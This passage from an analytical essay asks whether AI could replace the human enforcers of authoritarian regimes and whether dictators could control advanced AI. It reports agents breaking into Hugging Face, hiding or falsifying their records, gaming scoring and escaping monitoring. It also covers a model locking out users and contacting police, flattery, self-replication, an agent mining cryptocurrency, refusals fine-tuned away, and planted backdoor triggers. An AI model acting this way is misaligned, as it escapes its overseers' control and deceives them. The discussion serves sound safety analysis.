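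Armed drones are much further along, because killing from the air is easier than making an arrest. By most estimates, drones now cause the majority of casualties in Ukraine. Both armies still need infantry to take and hold ground, and crews to launch, supply and repair the drones. A ruler could already use drones to do much of the killing in a crackdown on a public square, but searching houses, guarding prisons and keeping a city quiet for ten years still take a lot of people.

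Automated systems would also need engineers to maintain them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, discusses an article in which he and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who ended up selling the throne. The ruler could not evaluate their work, and they could harm him by delaying alerts by a few hours while a rival marched on the capital. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin tried to keep them with deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. Gunitsky explains that a regime can't know in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all.

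A ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would still depend on the engineers who build it. This is a smaller weakness than the one he has now, because he can watch and pay a few hundred engineers far more easily than a million soldiers. The engineers would also find it hard to overthrow him openly, since they have no troops, though they might build hidden loyalties into the systems.

Finally, the ruler needs control of the weights, because whoever holds them can retrain the system or switch it off. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate its flagship data centre in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky points out that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone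 until the controls ended on 30 June. A foreign ministry that relied on them would have needed people to take over the work at short notice.

He compares rented AI with the foreign guards that rulers have hired for centuries, such as the Varangians who protected the Byzantine emperors. Foreigners are useful because they have no relatives in rival factions. Renting AI from American companies also lowers the risk of a palace coup, but it gives Washington more influence over the ruler because those companies answer to the American government.

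### Seeing is not enforcing

Until such machines exist, rulers face what Lian calls the "last-mile problem," in which AI can find a dissident but unreliable henchmen have to punish him.

Two Russian cases illustrate how many people are still needed to turn surveillance footage into a punishment. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a 15-year-old girl from the Stavropol region who got 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny", the surname of the dead opposition leader, on a bus stop. It also describes a pensioner in Astrakhan who got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Surveillance footage led the police to both of them, but officers still had to open the cases and bring the suspects in, and judges had to sentence them.

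Suppose that punishing a graffiti writer after he is identified takes four people, and that each independently does his part 90% of the time. All four will do so about 66% of the time. If the police used to identify one graffiti writer in five, the state punished about 13% of them. With cameras that identify 99%, it punishes about 65%. The cameras make punishment five times as likely, but improving them further would add almost nothing. If a crisis makes each of the four only 50% reliable, the state punishes about 6%, less than it did before it had cameras.

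A ruler can respond by using AI to monitor his own officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians could not fully observe what they wanted or did. AI tools can now merge and analyse records that used to be kept in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. China has tried a similar system, called Zero Trust, against corruption. According to Gunitsky, it compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The monitored officials objected, and local governments began to scale it back in 2019.

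Close monitoring of enforcers changes when they desert. An official's pay and punishment both depend on the regime lasting long enough to deliver them. If he thinks it has a chance s of surviving, he obeys when

s × (w + p·c) ≥ b

With the earlier numbers (a reward w of 2, a punishment c of 50 and a gain from disobedience b of 10), a soldier whose chance p of getting caught is one in five obeys only while he thinks the regime is at least 83% likely to survive. If he is certain to get caught, he obeys until he thinks the regime's chance of survival is below about 19%. (This leaves out the risk that a new government will punish him for having obeyed, which would make him desert sooner.) Better monitoring could therefore let a regime survive many crises that would once have brought it down. It can't save a regime whose soldiers are sure it will fall, and they judge this partly by whether nearby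 units are still shooting.

### Iran, January 2026

Anastasopoulos and Lian say foreign Shia militias helped Iran's regime put down the protests of January 2026. They also say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, but give no source. The Iranian government acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, while HRANA, an Iranian rights group based in the United States, had confirmed roughly 7,000 by February. The government cut off the internet during the worst of the killing, so the true number could be well above HRANA's, but nobody outside the regime knows by how much.

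These events support only half of the last-mile argument. Surveillance couldn't stop the protests, and the regime needed large numbers of armed men to end them. But enough of those men obeyed, and no large unit appears to have changed sides as Marcos's helicopter crews did. The use of foreign militias may help explain this. A man from another country has less reason to sympathise with a crowd in Isfahan, so his b is lower. That is why rulers have long liked to use foreigners against their own people.

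Even after a regime wins, the enforcers it relied on can take it over. According to an article summary in Journal of Democracy's *Editor's Note*, the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic, have gone from the regime's "chief coercive tool" to "the regime itself" since the US-Israeli war in Iran. Cameras cannot prevent such a takeover if the people who take over also run the cameras. Machines that obeyed only the ruler could prevent it, which is a large part of their appeal.

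### Would the machines obey?

In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that current autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He expects that AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limits.

Anthropic has tried to train its model, Claude, to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company asks the model to think of itself as one of the many hands that such seizures have always needed. The constitution applies to Anthropic's generally available models, and the company notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

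OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec, which since 2025 has ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. In February 2025, however, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. No Chinese developer seems to have published a rule against helping its own government with repression.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused about nine in ten of Liu and colleagues' requests for help with repression, so they seem to follow such rules fairly well when a request is explicit.

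Models have been much more willing to help with small-scale dishonesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people or language models report die rolls on somebody else's behalf, with more money for higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the people did not fully comply, but the models usually did. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and lying about dice is very different from arresting a dissident. Still, this is one of the few experiments that gave people and machines the same improper order.

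Occasionally a model has gone further than refusing. In 2025 tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes locked the users out or wrote to journalists and the police. The tests were artificial, but they would still give a dictator reason to worry about renting such a model for his interior ministry.

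Much of the work of repression looks harmless, however. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order means, but a model asked to merge two lists of addresses may be unable to tell that the police will use the result to make arrests. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that scanned Western social media for posts about protests in China. The users claimed to be sending the tool's reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's investigators, rather than ChatGPT, worked out what the code was for.

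If a model did recognise an order and refuse, its copies would probably refuse as well. In the 20-unit example, independent refusals stopped the crackdown about 2% of the time. If 20 copies of one model ran those units, and there was a 30% chance that its training had left it unwilling to attack a crowd, the crackdown would fail about 30% of the time. But the ruler's engineers could find this out in advance by giving the model the order a thousand times in a simulation, and retrain it if it refused. A general has no comparable way to find out which soldiers would shoot. The main uncertainty would be whether the model behaved the same way outside the simulation.

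Because models can be retrained, their refusals can also restrain only a government that lacks the weights or the skill to change them. If Claude refuses a request, a government that rents it has to reword the request, split the job into pieces that look harmless or go elsewhere. A government that has a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away, as Perplexity did with the political refusals in DeepSeek's R1. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to process military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibit military use. China also trains its own models, and Russia can start from Chinese ones. A poorer government would need only a few competent engineers to retrain an open-weight model.

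American developers' rules therefore offer little protection to someone in Xinjiang. They offer more protection to people in countries, such as the United States, whose governments have to buy the best models from the companies that wrote the rules. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a government can make a company give up a limit on mass surveillance.

### What AI does now and what it leaves to people

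*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes how security forces already use AI to go through messages, social media posts, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could. Advanced models are getting cheaper to run, so governments with fewer resources can afford to do this too. The table gives a rough division of labour.

| Task | What AI does now | What people still do |
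|---|---|---|
| Finding a known person | Matches faces against files | Choose whom to look for and check the match |
| Reading messages and posts | Sorts and flags them in bulk | Decide which flags matter and what to do |
| Propaganda | Writes text and presents the news | Decide what the line is |
| Office work | Drafts documents and processes routine cases | Sign decisions and handle unusual cases |
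| Military command | Sorts sensor data and drafts options | Choose and take responsibility |
| Clearing a crowd | Helps to guide drones | Give the order, advance and hold the streets |
| Arrests, interrogations and prisons | Very little | Nearly everything |

Propaganda is the easiest of these jobs to do without people. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that "these anchors don't need a salary or insurance". They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she ran onto the set of Russia's main evening news with an anti-war sign. Efforts to replace officials have produced more plans than results. Gunitsky quotes Russia's digital development minister as saying that AI could replace half the country's officials, "maybe slightly more".

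China's army says publicly that AI will not replace its commanders. War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* counted articles in the army's official newspaper which state that a human commander has the final decision over AI or bears responsibility for it, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's editors usually argue that only a person can bear the responsibility of war. These are keyword counts from a newspaper that prints only what the leadership approves, so they show the army's official position and not what its officers think. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six men he appointed to the army's top commission in 2022. If the newspaper stopped printing statements about human commanders' authority over AI, that would be a sign that he had begun to trust software more than generals.

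A clearer sign would be a government letting software order detentions without an official's approval. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that when humans must check alerts, the alerts pile up and much of AI's speed is wasted. Dropping the checks would multiply the effect of false alarms, so a regime would do it only if it were very confident in its software or indifferent to its mistakes. Robots that could arrest people without a human operator would matter even more, because enforcers now have the most chance to refuse during arrests.

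Payrolls are probably the best evidence of whether machines are replacing police and guards. If they were, regimes with the most surveillance technology would be spending less on these enforcers, or at least hiring fewer of them. Xu's study of Chinese counties found instead that spending on public security rose with digital surveillance, and the technology seems to have given enforcers more work.

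## Could a dictatorship keep control of AI more capable than its officials?

Most of the AI that security forces use today sorts and flags information, and an official can check its output. A ruler would have good reason to want a system that planned budgets or military campaigns better than any minister, but nobody in his government could fully judge its advice. His usual threats would also do little unless the system had something to lose.

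*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a ruler could lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if the software that ran his tax system failed in a crisis. He could also lose control while everyone still obeyed him, if an adviser began choosing his goals.

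### One mind to influence

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators are especially easy for an AI to control, and says that with a ruler like Putin or Maduro it would be "like stealing candy from a baby". He argues that one person makes the decisions in a dictatorship, so whoever controls that person controls the state. Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, and the people around them have always known how to exploit that. An AI adviser could learn to do the same, and it wouldn't need an army or a majority.

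In his book *Nexus*, Harari imagines a security program that wakes a dictator to tell him that his defence minister is about to kill him. The dictator can either kill a minister who may be innocent, which would leave the program with one fewer rival, or ignore the program and risk being killed by the minister.

The argument assumes that one person makes the decisions, which is only partly true in most dictatorships. An analysis in Fortune (2026) of why opening the economy has made some dictatorships more violent focuses on insiders, such as party officials and military officers, who fear that new businessmen and opposition leaders will push them aside. Where these insiders are strong, a dictator who loses their support risks a coup. They would also limit an AI adviser's influence. If it persuaded the ruler to dismiss half his generals, they might overthrow him before he could do it.

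Ruling parties also have committees, but these protect against an AI adviser only if it is a weak persuader. Suppose the adviser has a 30% chance of persuading any one leader to back a bad plan. If one leader decides alone, the plan goes through 30% of the time. If seven leaders vote independently, the adviser needs to persuade four of them, and the plan goes through only about 13% of the time. But if the adviser can persuade each leader 80% of the time, the committee approves the plan about 97% of the time, compared with 80% for one leader deciding alone.

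Committee members rarely make up their own minds, because they defer to the leader and read the same briefings. The Politburo Standing Committee, which runs China, has seven members, but Xi Jinping ended the presidential term limit in 2018 and filled the committee with allies in 2022. Harari's account fits North Korea well and today's China fairly well. It fits China in the 2000s much less well, because Hu Jintao had to bargain with colleagues who owed him little.

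Rival agencies can help a ruler by giving him another source of information. Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard, controlled much of what reached the emperor on Capri and used this to destroy his rivals. According to the ancient historian Josephus, he fell because the emperor's sister-in-law, Antonia, got a letter past him. Tiberius had him executed in AD 31. If a modern ruler's army and secret police used AI from different developers, a conflict between their reports might alert him to a similar deception. If both used the same model, they would probably make the same errors.

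Harari's claim that autocrats are easy to manipulate is true of only some kinds of manipulation. Stalin had thousands of loyal officers arrested or shot on false suspicions, but in 1941 he dismissed accurate warnings that Germany was about to attack. It seems easy to turn a paranoid ruler against people and hard to convince him of anything unwelcome, so an AI adviser could easily manipulate him by feeding his suspicions.

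There is good evidence that AI can persuade ordinary people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in about 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. But these were short debates between strangers with nothing at stake, and a ruler has decades of practice at suspecting people who want something from him.

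The dictator also has to trust the AI, and Harari thinks this trust is the only thing missing for an algorithmic takeover. He considers such a takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion, and thinks it would happen more easily in an authoritarian regime once the people at the top trusted the algorithm enough.

Even a trusted AI adviser would steer the ruler only if it had some disposition to do so. The simplest such disposition is flattery, which requires no hidden plan. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and the company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. Engineers who tuned an adviser on a dictator's own ratings would make the same mistake with a user nobody dared to correct. This would recreate the dictator's dilemma, with the ruler hearing what he wanted to hear even though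 the AI did not fear him. Flattery is probably the most likely way for AI to mislead a ruler in the next few years.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

AI agents can also escape their operators' control while doing the job they were given. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good several of its models were at hacking, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The company had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other, but they got both. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced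 the incident on 21 July.

Two staff members of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also found ways to falsify or delete the records of what they had done.

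The agents seem to have been trying to solve the test rather than gain power or freedom. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of that effort, and the outside investigators found that several of the agents' joint projects aimed to trick the scoring program. A security specialist quoted by TechCentral.ie points out that the researchers had given the agents about 200 impossible tasks. An official given an impossible quota may falsify the figures, but is unlikely to break into another company to do so.

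OpenAI promised stricter limits on internet access, better-isolated tests and closer monitoring. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

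Three weeks later, METR and Redwood disclosed more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

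OpenAI also held back a product, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

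OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, employed some of the best engineers in the field, and had full legal authority over its own computers, including the power to delete any of its models. It still could not reliably keep its agents within the limits it had set. The lesson is limited because it comes from a single company, the July agents were running with safeguards off, and OpenAI did regain control. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. OpenAI lost control of some agents but could still stop the training and hold back the product.

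A dictatorship could have done more to OpenAI, such as jailing its managers or seizing its servers. These powers might have made the company more careful beforehand, but they would not have given anyone more control over the agents once they were loose.

### Chernobyl and Wuhan

A government can stop an AI system that has gone wrong only if somebody reports the problem. Authoritarian governments have a poor record of learning about such problems, and the best-known case involves an emergency stop button.

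Soviet reactors of the type used at Chernobyl had a design flaw that, in some conditions, made the emergency shutdown button briefly raise the power before cutting it. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the effect in 1983. According to a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, the designers told other plants and intended to restrict how the reactors could operate, but they imposed no restrictions and the matter was apparently forgotten. A 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant had already exposed related weaknesses, and the state kept the details secret.

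On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a test, and the reactor exploded. The government told the public nothing for almost three days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The Soviet account that summer mostly blamed the operators, and a court sentenced the plant's director and two of his senior staff to ten years. The three had made serious mistakes, but nobody had properly warned them that the button could be dangerous, and no court tried the designers.

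The early weeks of Covid-19 are a closer parallel because China had built a reporting system to prevent this problem. After officials hid cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2003, the government set up a computer network that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to Beijing. The New York Times later reported that when doctors in Wuhan began seeing a strange pneumonia in December 2019, local health officials wanted to decide which cases counted, and hospitals deferred to them. On 3 January police made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat, sign a statement that he had spread false information. Li died of Covid-19 the next month. The authorities confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people and locked down Wuhan three days later.

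Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated that taking the same measures one week earlier would have cut cases by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. These figures come from a model, and officials acting in early January would have known less than the model assumes. But they give an idea of how much harm a few weeks of silence can do when a problem grows by itself. A fault in an AI system that can copy itself or recruit other agents might also grow by itself.

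China's system for reporting computer security incidents depends on whether people dare to use it. Its rules look strict, and since November 2025 operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within an hour. By comparison, OpenAI took six days after the attack ended to notice it. But the SARS-era network was also supposed to be fast.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud computing division found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used all over the world, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it, which is normal practice. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. The penalty was mild, but it taught engineers to think about whom they might offend before reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it.

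Companies in democracies hide faults as well. Boeing did not tell airline pilots about software on its 737 MAX that could push the nose down, and two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. But courts, journalists and Congress then obtained and published the company's internal messages. Hugging Face was also free to talk about the attack on it, and METR was free to publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Outsiders still depend heavily on a company's cooperation to learn about its systems. A Chinese equivalent of METR could send its findings to a ministry but could hardly publish them over the ministry's objections.

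Harari sees the lack of self-correction as the weakness of what he calls Leninist AI. A central system that processes all of a country's information might make better decisions than Soviet planners did, but it would sometimes be badly wrong, and nobody would have the authority to say so. Relying on one system also makes errors harder to catch. In early 2025 local governments across China rushed to install DeepSeek's models, and the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees" based on them. If three different systems each miss a certain kind of fraud 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases, while three copies of one system could all miss it once in ten.

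### The power to stop

An authoritarian government does have one real advantage, the ability to stop things quickly. When the second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, two days before the American regulator did. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. With a phone call, such a state could stop a company from training a dangerous model, without having to justify the order in court.

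A dictatorship could also stop every company at once. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace AI development, but each has to worry about what the other does. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. A government that could order both to slow down would remove that worry, at least within its own borders.

A dictatorship can have fewer AI companies to coordinate, as in Russia, where Sberbank and Yandex dominate, but in China Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and several other developers compete.

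China would also find it easier to ground a foreign aircraft than to halt a national project. Grounding the 737 MAX hurt an American manufacturer during a trade war, while halting China's best AI model would help the United States in a race that Xi wants to win. Veitch expects AI to become steadily harder to withdraw as governments build it into their basic functions. A ruler whose police, tax office and censors all ran on one system would have to think hard before switching it off.

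OpenAI already had the power to stop its agents in July, but it didn't do so in time because it didn't know what they were doing.

### What China says about losing control

Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI under President Biden, argues that China may be dangerously overconfident that it can control the technology, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* He also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so he is not a neutral observer. Chinese policy documents suggest that at least some officials take the danger seriously.

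The first version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and called for people to keep the final say over important decisions. Between the two versions, the government added AI safety to its national emergency plan, alongside dangers such as epidemics. Xi also agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

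But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The rules companies must meet before releasing a chatbot mostly concern what it says. None of the 31 risks in the compulsory tests is about a system acting against its operators. Officials say they want "controllable" AI, a word that covers both a system that obeys its users and a chatbot that avoids discussing Tiananmen. A company could easily do well on one and badly on the other, and the state checks what chatbots say far more carefully than whether they obey their users.

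Chinese developers publish relatively little about such dangers. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for risks and be more open about them. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded seven leading developers on safety. It failed DeepSeek and Zhipu, and the highest-graded American company, Anthropic, got only a C+. The institute acknowledged that China already regulates AI by law, which gives companies there less reason to publish policies of their own.

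Some Chinese work on loss of control is frank, however. In late 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves when told to. Meta's model succeeded in five out of ten attempts and Alibaba's in nine. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, Alibaba researchers disclosed that during training the agent had used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside machine, though nobody had asked it to do either. The company's firewall flagged the activity, and the team tightened its controls.

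This is much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but it is the same kind of failure. A Chinese company chose to publish it, so fear evidently doesn't stop everyone from disclosing such failures. It is less clear whether Alibaba would have published it if the agent had broken into a ministry.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI adviser might also serve somebody other than the ruler because its builders designed it to. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and compares such a system to a human spy, who appears to follow the rules while working for someone else. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company who has replaced his engineers with AI systems that obey only him. He could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, without anyone else needing to know, and each generation could do the same to the next until one ran military robots.

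A dictator faces the same danger from the engineers who run his surveillance software, since they could hold back warnings of a coup. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* gives the example of June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow and Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a similar crisis, a future ruler might rely on engineers who had already made a deal with the rebels.

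One person with access to the training data might be able to tamper with a model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Loyalty to a plotter is much more complex than producing gibberish, and nobody knows whether it would be as easy to install.

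Testing an AI from outside is a poor way to find a trigger. A four-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10^16 phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years.

Auditors do better when they can inspect a model's weights and training data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, even when this made the answers worse, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the weights and data succeeded, one of them largely by searching the data. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A ruler who rents AI from abroad has only the fourth team's access, but one who owns his models could do what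 the other three teams did, provided that his auditors were competent and not in the plot themselves.

The ruler might prefer to interrogate the engineers. Suppose 200 people worked on a model and one of them planted a loyalty in it. If harsh interrogation makes a guilty engineer confess 90% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, the ruler can expect about 60 false confessions and at most one true one. Soviet interrogators got engineers to confess to sabotage that had never happened, beginning with the 1928 trial of mining engineers from the Shakhty region.

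A true confession would still be valuable, because the ruler could check it. If an engineer names a trigger phrase, somebody can type it in and see what the model does. But the guilty engineer may have left the country or may work for a foreign supplier. There may be no guilty engineer if the fault came from planted web pages or from unforeseen effects of training. Punishment would then produce false confessions, and the model would go on behaving as before.

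Interrogations would also make the remaining engineers less useful. Those who notice a model behaving oddly are best placed to uncover any hidden loyalty it has, but they would have reason to keep quiet, because interrogators would first ask who had worked on the model.

Forethought recommends auditing models, their training data and the code used to train them, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. A dictator could do both if he could find auditors he trusted. Forethought also recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. That rule would protect a country from its ruler as well as from his engineers, so a dictator has little reason to adopt it.
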